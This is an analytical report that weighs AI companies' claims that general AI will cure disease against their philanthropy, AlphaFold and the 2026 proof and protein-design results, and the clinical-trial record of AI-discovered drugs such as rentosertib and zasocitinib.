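- **Alzheimer's disease.** In April 2026 Jacob Trefethen, in *AI for Alzheimer’s*, said it was finalising more than $100 million in grants to six research institutions.
- **Open data.** Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. The University of North Carolina's cancer centre received $40 million to generate data for personalised cancer vaccines, according to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026).
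- **Community health.** Makanju, in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, committed $100 million to improving health outcomes.

Together these come to about a third of the first year's target.

Anthropic supports scientists mostly by giving them access to its own product. Its AI for Science programme began in May 2025 with up to $20,000 of free Claude credits per applicant, according to the University of British Columbia's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). In July 2026 it offered up to $50,000 in credits for research on rare diseases (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced another 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year. By late October the company had supported hundreds of projects, according to its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026). At $20,000 to $50,000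 each, those projects would have received between $4 million and $50 million in credits at list prices. Anthropic's *Partnerships* also lists a pledge of $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science.

The table shows how long each company takes to earn the same amount in revenue. The annual revenue figures are about $350 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2024, $110 billion for Microsoft in its 2018 financial year, and $13 billion for OpenAI in 2025. The figure for Anthropic is quarterly revenue of $11.5 billion, for the second quarter of 2026.

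| Programme | Commitment | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Google.org's 2026 science competition | $36 million in total | 54 minutes |
| Microsoft's AI for Earth | $10 million a year | 48 minutes |
| Anthropic's Genesis Mission pledge | $50 million a year | Under 10 hours |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | At least $1 billion in a year | About 4 weeks |

Alphabet's capital spending in 2024 was about $52.5 billion, or $36 million every six hours. A grant can be useful even if it is a small share of a company's revenue, and $1.6 million can pay for a lot of research in Cape Town. But apart from the OpenAI Foundation's, these budgets are too small to do much to justify building AGI. The foundation's $1 billion is about a seventh of the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget, though only part of that $1 billion is for medicine. The foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, so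 how much it can give depends on the company's success.

### Good works as insurance

Business researchers have found that good works can protect a company when something goes wrong. In theory, people who think well of a company are readier to see a failure as an accident than as a sign of bad character. Paul Godfrey, Craig Merrill and Jared Hansen tested this in a 2009 paper in the Strategic Management Journal, using 178 lawsuits and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. They compared each company's share price movement with its normal expected movement. Companies with a record of activities that benefited society at large lost less value. Activities aimed at a company's own trading partners gave no protection.

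If this applies to AI companies, grants for Alzheimer's research or flood warnings should protect a company's reputation better than cheap subscriptions for scientists, because the scientists are also customers. But the study measured investors' reactions, and investors may forgive a company more easily than the public does. Companies that give generously may also be better managed, which could explain part of the difference.

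### Signs of benefit and signs of publicity

Evidence of a reputational motive is easiest to find in the timing of announcements. Google launched AI for Social Good less than five months after it responded to staff protests by saying it would not renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The OpenAI Foundation announced its $25 billion commitment alongside a corporate restructuring that many critics had opposed. Anthropic announced its subscriptions for scientists 12 days after Amodei's post on trust, and its Genesis Mission pledge and list of 20 scientific partners in the five weeks before its November video for investors. But AI for Science was more than a year old by then, and AI for Earth had no obvious scandal to cover up. Large technology companies are also nearly always in some controversy, so almost any launch date can look suspicious.

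Comparing what a company spends on publicity with what it spends on the work would reveal more, but companies rarely publish their publicity spending. Their grants are easier to see. Microsoft's first 20 AI for Earth grants were worth $235,000 in total, all of it in computing time on its own cloud service, according to Microsoft's *AI for Earth and Our Oceans* (2017). Credits cost a company less than their list price, and researchers who use them learn its product. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026) treats Anthropic's rare disease grants as part of a push into the health-care market, alongside a new product for scientists and the company's own drug discovery programme. The search for customers may explain such credits better than charity or reputation does, though it is a weaker explanation for cash given to a university laboratory.

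Independent evaluation has to cover results as well as grant applications. Google used outside reviewers to help choose its winners, according to ESG News' *Google Launches $30M AI for Science Initiative*, but their selection shows only that the projects looked promising. The OpenAI Foundation is funding a better check in one case. Its grantee OpenADMET will run blind competitions to predict how drugs move through the body, much as CASP did for protein structures.

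The Alzheimer's programme will be harder to judge. Trefethen calls it "a clear test of AI's ability to change what is possible in human health", but he sets no deadline or measure of success. The grants also support work that needs little AI, such as trials of lithium orotate and the shingles vaccine. Gizmodo noted that clinical trials feature prominently in the foundation's publicity. If one of those old treatments worked, patients would benefit and the foundation would deserve credit for funding the work, but the result would be little evidence of what AI can do.

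It also matters whether a project lasts. According to Microsoft, AI for Earth eventually made more than 850 grants in 110 countries, and its grantees had written more than 80 research papers by 2020. These figures measure activity and don't show whether any forest or species is better off. In 2020 Microsoft turned its attention to the Planetary Computer, a large library of environmental data, and in April 2021 it opened the Hub, a free online workspace where researchers could analyse the data. It closed the Hub in June 2024. The data library survived, so the programme left something useful behind, but people with active projects in the Hub had to find another way to use the data, according to Wynn and Dockstader, writing on the blog of Esri, which sells an alternative.

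Google, too, says it is shifting its focus from individual faculty to networks and organisations, such as those its $20 million AI and science fund supports. It announced the change in *Beyond the Research Scholar program*, along with $4.7 million for 87 academics.

### Flood forecasting

Google's flood forecasts are a good programme to examine because they can be checked against what rivers later do. The company issued its first alerts around Patna, India, in 2018. Although that was also the year of the Project Maven controversy, the alerts began shortly before Google launched AI for Social Good and have continued far longer than a publicity campaign needs to. By November 2024, Google said its forecasts covered 700 million people in 100 countries.

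The best evidence on the accuracy of Google's flood forecasts is a 2024 paper in Nature by Grey Nearing and colleagues, most of them at Google. Many rivers, especially in poor countries, have no gauges to measure their flow. The researchers trained a neural network on weather data and river records from 5,680 gauges, then tested it at gauges they had left out of its training. Its forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, same-day estimates from the Global Flood Awareness System, a public European service. Google's researchers were testing their own model, but they compared it with measured river flows as well as the European system, and they published their results for others to examine.

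Google issues flood forecasts for areas where 700 million people live, but many of them may never receive a warning, or may ignore one because an earlier alarm was false. The benefit depends on how many people move their families, animals or belongings in time. Nobody should withhold flood warnings for an experiment, but researchers could give randomly chosen villages extra help in spreading them and then survey households after a flood.

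Flood forecasting, another narrow system, does well on accuracy and persistence, but the size of its benefit is much less certain than the coverage figure suggests.

### Who decides what is good

Some scholars have criticised the phrase "social good", though they mostly welcome better flood warnings. Ben Green argued in 2019 that computer scientists often judge social good by intuition, which hides political disagreement about what a good society is. He also objected that they tend to assume technical improvements will lead to social ones. In 2021 João Magalhães and Nick Couldry went further, arguing that "social good" projects let technology companies define social problems in ways that require the companies' own data and computing.

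The companies' own labels support some of this criticism. Ten of the 12 latest posts in the *AI for Good* section of Microsoft's blog are about AI adoption, jobs, teaching or investment, including one that announces a $19 billion AI investment in Canada. Google.org put two projects on fusion devices under "climate resilience", next to one that aims to give people in the Sahel earlier warning of flash floods. Fusion might one day reduce emissions, but it won't help people in the Sahel survive next year's storms.

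Letting recipients decide how to spend grants is a good answer to the complaint that companies choose the problems. The OpenAI Foundation awarded $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 American community organisations, although a further $9.5 million went to groups that use AI, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Anthropic works with the Monarch Initiative, an international group of rare disease researchers, and admits that Claude can't help where data are too scarce or too badly organised.

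People close to the companies have also asked for stricter evidence. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) calls for randomised trials of AI in high-stakes uses, and for monitoring after release to check that it works and is safe. Jeff Dean is Google's chief scientist, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since agreed to join Anthropic. Another co-author, Emma Pierson, would rather risk cancer than see AI move so fast. The companies could answer much of the criticism by applying the paper's proposals to their own programmes.

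### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Google received more than 3,000 entries for 17 awards, so many good projects must have narrowly missed out. It could start by having an outside group follow the winners and the strongest rejected applicants for five years, to see whether the winners produced more useful tools or whether similar work happened anyway. If the winners did much better, the grants would have done real good, whatever Google's motives.

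To judge a company's motives, researchers would need to see what it does when a programme stops bringing good publicity. A company that mainly wants to benefit the public is likely to set targets in advance, publish failures and keep funding a dull project that works, while one that mainly wants to improve its reputation is likely to prefer new announcements and drop old projects once attention fades. Internal budgets would also help, especially if they showed whether the programme's money came from research or marketing.

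A programme can both benefit the public and improve a company's reputation. The activities that protected the companies Godfrey and colleagues studied may well have helped people, and a flood warning from Google is just as useful to the family that receives it even if Google also hoped for good publicity.

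## Do narrow scientific successes show what general AI will bring?

Amodei called AlphaFold a proof of principle, using a narrow program as evidence about a far broader kind of AI. This is the step from premise 2 to premise 3 of the science justification. The strength of that evidence depends on why AlphaFold worked and whether the same reasons apply to cancer or ageing. Newer evidence comes from general-purpose models, which have begun to make important discoveries themselves.

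### What made AlphaFold possible

AlphaFold 2 benefited from the large, clean set of examples in the Protein Data Bank, a precise target (the position of each atom), and a regular check on its answers in the CASP contest.

Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, give a similar list of features that make a scientific problem suitable for AI, and add repeatable experiments, well-understood errors and simulators that can produce extra data. They think CASP's critical contribution was to state the problem clearly and score every answer the same way, which mobilised a whole field long before DeepMind entered.

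In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) points out that people usually give a predictive model its problem, training data and measure of success. He doesn't count AlphaFold as a step in which a machine took over the scientist's job, though he is optimistic about AI in science. He led the work on Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in the laboratory, and he thinks progress towards automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 is ahead of schedule.

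Other fields have these advantages to very different degrees.

| Field | Data | Target | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | About 200,000 solved structures | Positions of atoms | Comparison with experiment |
| Mathematics | Large libraries of proofs | An exact statement | A computer can check a formal proof |
| Materials | Many calculations, fewer measurements | Clear for stability, less so for usefulness | Somebody has to make the material |
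| Cancer | Scattered, in formats that don't match | Longer survival, in many different diseases | Trials that can last years |
| Ageing | Few long-term records | No agreed short-term measure | Decades, in people |

Mathematics has a more exact target than protein structure prediction and a better way to check answers. A program also needs less data, because it can attempt a proof, find out whether it works and try again, much as AlphaZero learned by playing against itself.

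Materials science is an intermediate case. DeepMind's program GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, and according to Channing and Ghosh, outside researchers had made 736 of them, or about one in 3,000. The gap reflects how much quicker it is to predict a crystal than to make one, and doesn't mean the other predictions are wrong. Even a stable crystal may be useless in a battery.

These conditions apply to tasks rather than whole diseases. Reading mammograms, one part of cancer medicine, has a large stock of labelled images, a fairly clear question and later diagnoses to check the answers against. Finding a cancer treatment that nobody has thought of has very little of this. A narrow tool will often be enough for tasks that share AlphaFold's advantages, and AlphaFold's success is a poor guide to what any AI will achieve on tasks that lack them.

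### How much AlphaFold should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes the point more exact. Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it was more likely to appear with the hypothesis true than with it false. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 30% chance that general AI will cure most major diseases within ten years of being built. If it will, she would have put the chance of a narrow success like AlphaFold at 90%. If it won't, she would still have put it at 80%, because the data and the tests existed either way. Her new estimate is

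(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 33%.

AlphaFold has changed her estimate by less than three percentage points, and it would not have changed it at all if the two chances had been equal. The fact that AlphaFold surprised many biologists makes no difference by itself, because only the ratio of the two chances matters. Chances of 9% and 8% give the same answer as 90% and 80%.

A defender of the companies can dispute the ratio. AlphaFold showed that a neural network can find patterns in a part of biology where other methods had failed for decades, and perhaps that was much less likely in a world where AI never cures much. If she lowers that probability from 80% to 50%, her estimate rises to 44%, a real change. But it is hard to see why the probability should be that low, since the Protein Data Bank and CASP did not depend on general AI.

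Adding more examples helps less than it seems to, because the examples aren't independent evidence. Ten independent successes with the same ratio would take her from 30% to 58%, but most of the actual successes share one explanation, which is that scientists chose problems with good data and clear tests. Hassabis has said in talks that he looks for problems with a vast number of possible answers, a clear measure to optimise, and plenty of data or a good simulator. That is a sensible way to pick projects, but it makes the successes a biased sample of scientific problems.

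Accuracy on one task also may not carry over to another. Channing and Ghosh describe a transformer that learned to predict the paths of planets very accurately without learning the law of gravity. Researchers examined the forces it had inferred and found that they were nothing like Newton's.

In *Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička (2026) treats AlphaFold's development as an illustration of a wider move from narrow systems towards universal ones. AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules. But it still only predicts structures, so this is weak evidence that the same path leads to a system that can run a research programme.

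Some observations would change her estimate a great deal. One would be a general model picking a neglected cause of Alzheimer's disease and designing a drug for it that clearly slows the disease in a large trial. She might put the chance of seeing this within an agreed period at 50% if general AI will cure most diseases and 5% if it won't. Seeing it would then raise her estimate from 30% to 81%. Anyone who would raise their estimate after such a success must also lower it if the period ends without one, in her case to 18%.

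### The Riemann hypothesis and other computer-checked proofs

The most impressive discovery by a general-purpose model so far is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that supposed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge's proof is written in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

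An expert worked on the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis for months. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a Quanta Magazine account in which Alpöge repeatedly guided Claude. Alpöge wrote, in a remark quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof also builds on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that people had spent years writing, so, like AlphaFold, it depended partly on earlier human work.

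The checking was mostly automatic. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Specialists had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, some by outside contributors, accepted the proof. For *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks on university servers with Claude's help. All 175,187 files compiled, and a separately written checker found no errors in nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a related family of functions.

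A certificate doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge said that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's guide, 265 pages long on 22 November, reduced the central step to 13 simpler assertions but did not prove any of them outright. Three days later a shortened proof of about 76,000 lines appeared, which he also checked. Mathematicians will want to understand the ideas, but they can already rely on the theorem.

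OpenAI's October 2026 release of several hundred mathematical results involved much less human guidance, since most came from a single prompt. This makes it better evidence than the Riemann proof for Jedlička's claim that people no longer necessarily supply the main knowledge and creative ideas behind a discovery. But the results were checked less completely. Torres reports that in mid-November nobody had yet run the full set of tests on many of the Lean proofs.

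Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on a limit of such tests. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came with a written proof and a Lean proof, and the two don't correspond. A Lean check establishes the formal statement but doesn't test the written argument. Biology has a similar but larger problem, because a test can show that a molecule sticks to a protein without showing that it helps patients.

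### A new enzyme system, and who found it

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. That is nearly 20,000 agent-hours, or about as many hours as one person works in ten years.

A dispute about priority arose within weeks. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people at Anthropic had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

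If Anthropic is right, two groups reached the same result independently, which is common in science and would reflect well on Claude. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the agents did the searching but people did more of the thinking. An outsider would need the full record of instructions to tell which account is right, and no proof checker can settle who deserves credit. The search again relied on shared databases built by many laboratories. Nobody knew by early October what the enzymes do, and computers can't find that out by checking a file, so somebody has to make the proteins and experiment with them. This discovery is therefore the weakest of the 2026 discoveries as evidence of what general AI can do alone, even though it is closer to medicine than a theorem about primes is.

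### General and specialised models on the same task

Protein design allows a more direct comparison. A common task is designing a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen spot on another protein, as many drugs do. Laboratories can test for binding far sooner than a clinical trial can show a benefit.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models can design proteins using only reasoning and computer code. GPT-6.2 designed proteins to bind five human proteins. A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 of them, or 10.9%, bound their targets. At least one design bound each target, but 18 of the 35 bound the same one, according to oaoage's Japanese summary, *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

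Specialised models turned GPT-6.2's shapes into amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised program from David Baker's group. Like GPT-6.2, RFdiffusion supplies only the shape and leaves the sequence and selection to other programs. This makes the comparison fairer than it might appear, although the two teams did not use identical targets and tests.

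In a second experiment, OpenAI's models rewrote the sequences of proteins whose shapes were already known. Of 182 redesigned sets of binding loops for small antibodies, 70% bound their targets, as did 66% of 272 redesigned fragments of antibody drugs. These rates are much higher because the models started from proteins that already worked.

OpenAI also compared its models with specialised ones in computer tests. The table combines success rates from 凤凰网 and oaoage. Only the first row comes from laboratory tests.

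| Task | OpenAI's models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Small binders | 10.9% (GPT-6.2) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Building a protein around a fixed piece | 43.7% (internal research model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Placing a small molecule on a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

These figures are striking for models not built for proteins, but a few qualifications apply, some of them OpenAI's own. On the second task, only an unreleased model beat RFdiffusion, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below it. The models may have memorised parts of some benchmarks. They are also still weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, the problem that AlphaFold solved. OpenAI also wrote in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, about an earlier model it had trained specially on proteins,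 that computer-only tests of such models are "often of limited value".

The specialised models have kept improving too. *Latent-X* (2025) introduced a newer specialised model and reported higher hit rates than RFdiffusion (2023) under identical conditions, including over 90% for one class of small ring-shaped molecules. Outperforming RFdiffusion therefore doesn't show that a general model is better than the best narrow tool.

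In Shanehsazzadeh (2026), *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, two of Anthropic's general Claude models ran specialised programs rather than replacing them. The models researched each target, chose where to bind it, installed open-source design tools and ranked the results. Ten programs generated the proteins' shapes, others generated almost all of the sequences, and three more predicted which designs would bind. Two outside laboratories then made and measured the designs without knowing which model had produced them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable results.

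People made none of the design decisions, but they chose the targets and wrote instructions of about 16,000 words, a third of them scientific guidance. They revised the other two-thirds over several trial runs until Claude could keep working for one or two days. The computing budget was $10,000 for a single target or $50,000 for 14 at once.

One of the targets, a protein called RBX1, had recently been used in an open design contest. Of the contest's 245 new designs, 9 bound to it (4%), compared with 28 of Claude's 90 (31%). Claude's best design also bound about 12 times as tightly as the winning entry when the laboratory measured both together. However, the contest's many entrants had different tools and budgets, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from Claude's judgement. According to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, Claude could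 also see the entries in four of the six contests that covered its targets, though it was instructed not to start from existing binders.

These experiments suggest that a general model can now operate narrow tools well and is a promising but weaker substitute for them. So far, it mostly saves expert labour. A laboratory without a protein designer could run a campaign like Claude's over a weekend, which would be a real benefit to small ones. The results contain few, if any, clear examples of binders that a skilled team with the same programs and budget could not have made.

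### What each side has to concede

Critics can no longer say that only narrow systems make discoveries. Javorsky said that ChatGPT isn't what is unlocking progress on cancer. That may still be true, but the same claim about mathematics is plainly false. The protein results are also a problem for Aguirre, who wants to forbid systems that are capable, general and able to act by themselves. Claude's campaigns saved work because such a system acted by itself for up to two days.

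The companies also face the difficulty that their best results come from problems in which a machine can check the answer, and medicine has few of those. Even their laboratory successes came from work that can be checked quickly. In December 2025 OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* reported that GPT-5 had made a standard method of copying DNA 79 times as efficient. Experimenters can repeat such a procedure quickly and count the results. Testing whether a protein binds to its target is slower than a Lean check, but it is still quick and gives a clear result. Binding is only a first step, since a binder may be unstable, harmful or useless in a patient. Small proteins of this kind are also not a standard type of drug, as pharmaphorum notes.

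The Riemann proof is still relevant to medicine, because it removes one reason for doubt. The person who gave general AI a 30% chance of curing most diseases might have divided her other 70% between two worries: a 25% chance that general models would never think well enough, and a 45% chance that they would, but that something else would hold medicine back. If the results of 2026 ruled out the first worry completely, her estimate would rise to 30/75, or 40%. That is generous, since skill in mathematics might not carry over to biology. The change is still larger than the one from AlphaFold, and all of her remaining doubt would be about what happens after somebody has a good idea.

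Companies can reply that general AI will create the conditions that medicine lacks, for example by finding a blood test that measures ageing or by simulating cells well enough to test drugs on them. This is possible and would matter a great deal, but AlphaFold is not evidence for it, because biologists had created the conditions AlphaFold needed before DeepMind started work on it.

### What would settle the question

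A fair contest would do much to answer this question for molecular design. Organisers could give the same new targets and the same budget to experts using specialised programs, a general model working alone, and a general model running the specialised programs. A laboratory would then test the designs without knowing who had made them. If the general model did best alone, narrow tools would no longer offer the same benefit. If it did best only when running the specialised programs, critics could reasonably ask for it to be used that way under close human control. The contest should also include a task with no quick answer, such as choosing which protein to target in a poorly understood disease, which organisers could score only once they had results from patients.

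The most useful measure for cures is the share of drugs that get through clinical trials, which Hassabis puts at about 10%. If the true success rate for drugs from general models were twice that, about 100 of them would have to finish testing before researchers could be fairly sure that the improvement wasn't luck. If the rate were 50%, about ten would be enough. The companies would have to register every candidate in advance, including those they later abandoned, and say how much of the work a general model had done. Otherwise, as with AlphaFold, nobody could tell from a few well-publicised successes how often the method fails.

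## Predicted cures and AI-discovered drugs against the record

Technology leaders have talked about curing all or most disease since at least 2016, and molecules found with AI's help have been entering clinical trials since 2015. Of the best-known forecasts, only the most modest has reached its deadline, and it was wrong.

### What company leaders predicted

Some of these statements are forecasts with a date, while others are goals or hopes, and headlines often don't distinguish between them. In September 2016 Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, the paediatrician Priscilla Chan, pledged $3 billion for medical research, with the goal of curing, preventing or managing all diseases in their children's lifetime. Managing a disease, as doctors already do with HIV, is much easier than curing it. The goal also did not depend on general AI.

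At the White House launch of Stargate in January 2025, Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle, described vaccines that would be designed with AI for each patient's tumour and made by robots in about 48 hours. He didn't say when patients could get them. Companies testing such vaccines at the time needed several weeks to make one for each patient. Altman said at the same event that diseases would "get cured at an unprecedented rate", also without giving a date.

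Hassabis and Amodei have been more specific. *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype* (Huffington, 2026) quotes remarks Hassabis made on the CBS programme 60 Minutes and a post by Amodei on X. The table lists these with their other forecasts.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Kind | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg and Chan, September 2016 | Cure, prevent or manage all diseases in their children's lifetime | Goal | About 2100 | Not due |
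| Amodei, October 2024 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years | Conditional forecast | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | No agreed starting date |
| Ellison, January 2025 | A personal cancer vaccine made in about 48 hours | Hope | None | Not testable |
| Altman, January 2025 | Diseases will "get cured at an unprecedented rate" | Forecast without a date | None | Not testable |
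| Hassabis, 2025 | Isomorphic Labs will have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials | Forecast | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Hassabis, 2025 | "we can cure all disease", "maybe within the next decade or so" | Hedged forecast | About 2035 | Not due |
| Altman, September 2025 | "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer" | Hope | None | Not testable |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Isomorphic's first clinical trials | Forecast | End of 2026 | Due within weeks |
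| Amodei, August 2026 | "possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years" | Forecast | 2031 to 2036 | Not due |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in under a decade | Forecast | November 2036 | Not due |

Amodei's statements are more consistent than they look. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and five to ten years after 2026 is the same period as in his August post. But that post was about what will be "possible", so he could claim to be right even if the science existed but most patients still had no treatment. He published it on 15 August, the same day he wrote that most people find the promise of curing cancer deceptive.

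### Isomorphic Labs and its first trials

Hassabis's failed forecast was about starting a trial, which is far easier than curing a disease. In 2025 he said that Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year. That July the company described to Fortune (2025) how it designs its own drugs and puts them into human trials. Its president, Colin Murdoch, said it was "staffing up" for the trials and would begin with cancer drugs, according to Clinical Trials Arena. In January 2026 Hassabis told an audience at Davos to expect the first trials by the end of 2026, Reuters reported in *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026).

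In May he gave Bloomberg a different explanation, saying that he "misspoke" and had meant pre-clinical trials, which use cells and animals rather than patients, and which Isomorphic had begun (Quartz, 2026). He wouldn't name the drug or the disease. His explanation may be true, but Murdoch was publicly describing preparations for human trials in July 2025, so the company left the wrong impression uncorrected for a long time.

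Investors don't seem to have minded that Isomorphic missed its first deadline. The company has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds, according to *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), and $7.1 billion of that came after the missed deadline. Its two rounds in 2026 were the largest in biotech that year (Jensen, *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, 2026). The company is pitching investors a set of models that go beyond AlphaFold 3 by estimating how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein, so that chemists can choose which molecules to make.

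Hassabis said in May that the company had shown its approach to be "fundamentally sound", but outsiders can't judge that yet. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced the $5 billion round on 17 November, it reported positive pre-clinical results in cancer and immunology, and Hassabis said the money would drive its first programmes "towards clinical trials". The company was therefore still describing trials as ahead of it about six weeks before the second deadline. A year's delay is common in drug development and doesn't mean the drugs are bad, but it shows that the head of the company could not predict its next step 12 months ahead, which is a reason for caution about what he expects in ten years.

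### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

Other companies have drugs in trials, but the number depends on what counts as AI-discovered. AI can pick the target (usually a protein that the drug acts on), design the molecule, or find a new use for an old drug, and chemists nearly always do some of the work. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a count of 75 AI-led molecules that had entered trials since 2015, of which 67 were still in trials in 2023.

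In February 2020 the company BenevolentAI used AI to search medical knowledge for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis pill. Trials later showed that it worked, and the FDA approved it for COVID-19 in 2022. Whether it counts as an approved treatment produced by AI depends on the definition, since people had designed the molecule years earlier. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026) write in *AI in Drug Discovery* that a limited number of "AI-assisted" drugs have won approval, a term broad enough to include cases like baricitinib.

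As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have approved a new molecule designed largely with AI. Two candidates are closest to approval, but people disagree about whether one of them counts as AI-designed.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. It has the best claim to being called AI-discovered, because software from its developer, Insilico Medicine, chose the target and designed the molecule. Researchers had already studied the target, a protein called TNIK, for years as a target for cancer drugs. The software's contribution was to connect it with fibrosis.

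The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Three groups of 18 took different doses for 12 weeks, and 17 patients took a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's own account of the trial, measures the benefit by forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Patients taking 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 millilitres on average (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while those on the placebo lost 20.3 (interval for the change −116.1 to 75.6). The standard drugs only slow the loss of lung function, so a real gain would be remarkable.

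However, the trial was too small to establish a benefit. The two intervals imply a difference of about 119 millilitres, with a confidence interval from roughly −10 to 245, which includes no benefit. The 60 mg group was also one of three, and the best result of several tends to shrink when somebody repeats the experiment. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that patients tolerated the drug, with rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium.

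Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose in phase 3. The trial will recruit 320 patients across China and treat them for 52 weeks (Drug Target Review). Its main measure is the yearly rate of decline in forced vital capacity (Respiratory Therapy). The earlier trial took nine months to enrol 71 people, and at that pace enrolling 320 would take more than three years. Even if Insilico recruits three times as fast, the last patient won't finish before late 2028.

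### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is much further ahead. Its owner, the Japanese company Takeda, has finished several phase 3 trials. *Q&A* (Chovatiya, 2026) describes two of them, which compared the drug with a placebo and an older pill in 693 and 1,108 patients. Takeda (2026) reported that about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. Between a quarter and a third had completely clear skin, and over 90% of those who responded kept the benefit to week 60, according to AJMC (2026).

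A harder test compared zasocitinib directly with deucravacitinib, a pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib, or roughly one extra patient in every four or five. Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, attributes the difference to how selectively zasocitinib blocks TYK2 and how long the effect lasts. She led the trial, so she isn't a neutral judge, but the difference is large. The FDA has given the drug a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

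It is clearer that zasocitinib works than that it is an AI-discovered drug. Nimbus Therapeutics developed the molecule with the software firm Schrödinger and later sold it to Takeda. Schrödinger's programs mostly calculate from physics how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein, and use machine learning to extend those calculations to far more molecules than anyone could simulate one by one. People who count zasocitinib as AI-discovered point out that chemists could not have searched so widely without such software. Those who don't count it call this computational chemistry, which is decades old, and add that AI did not choose the target. Deucravacitinib, which has the same target, had been on sale since 2022.

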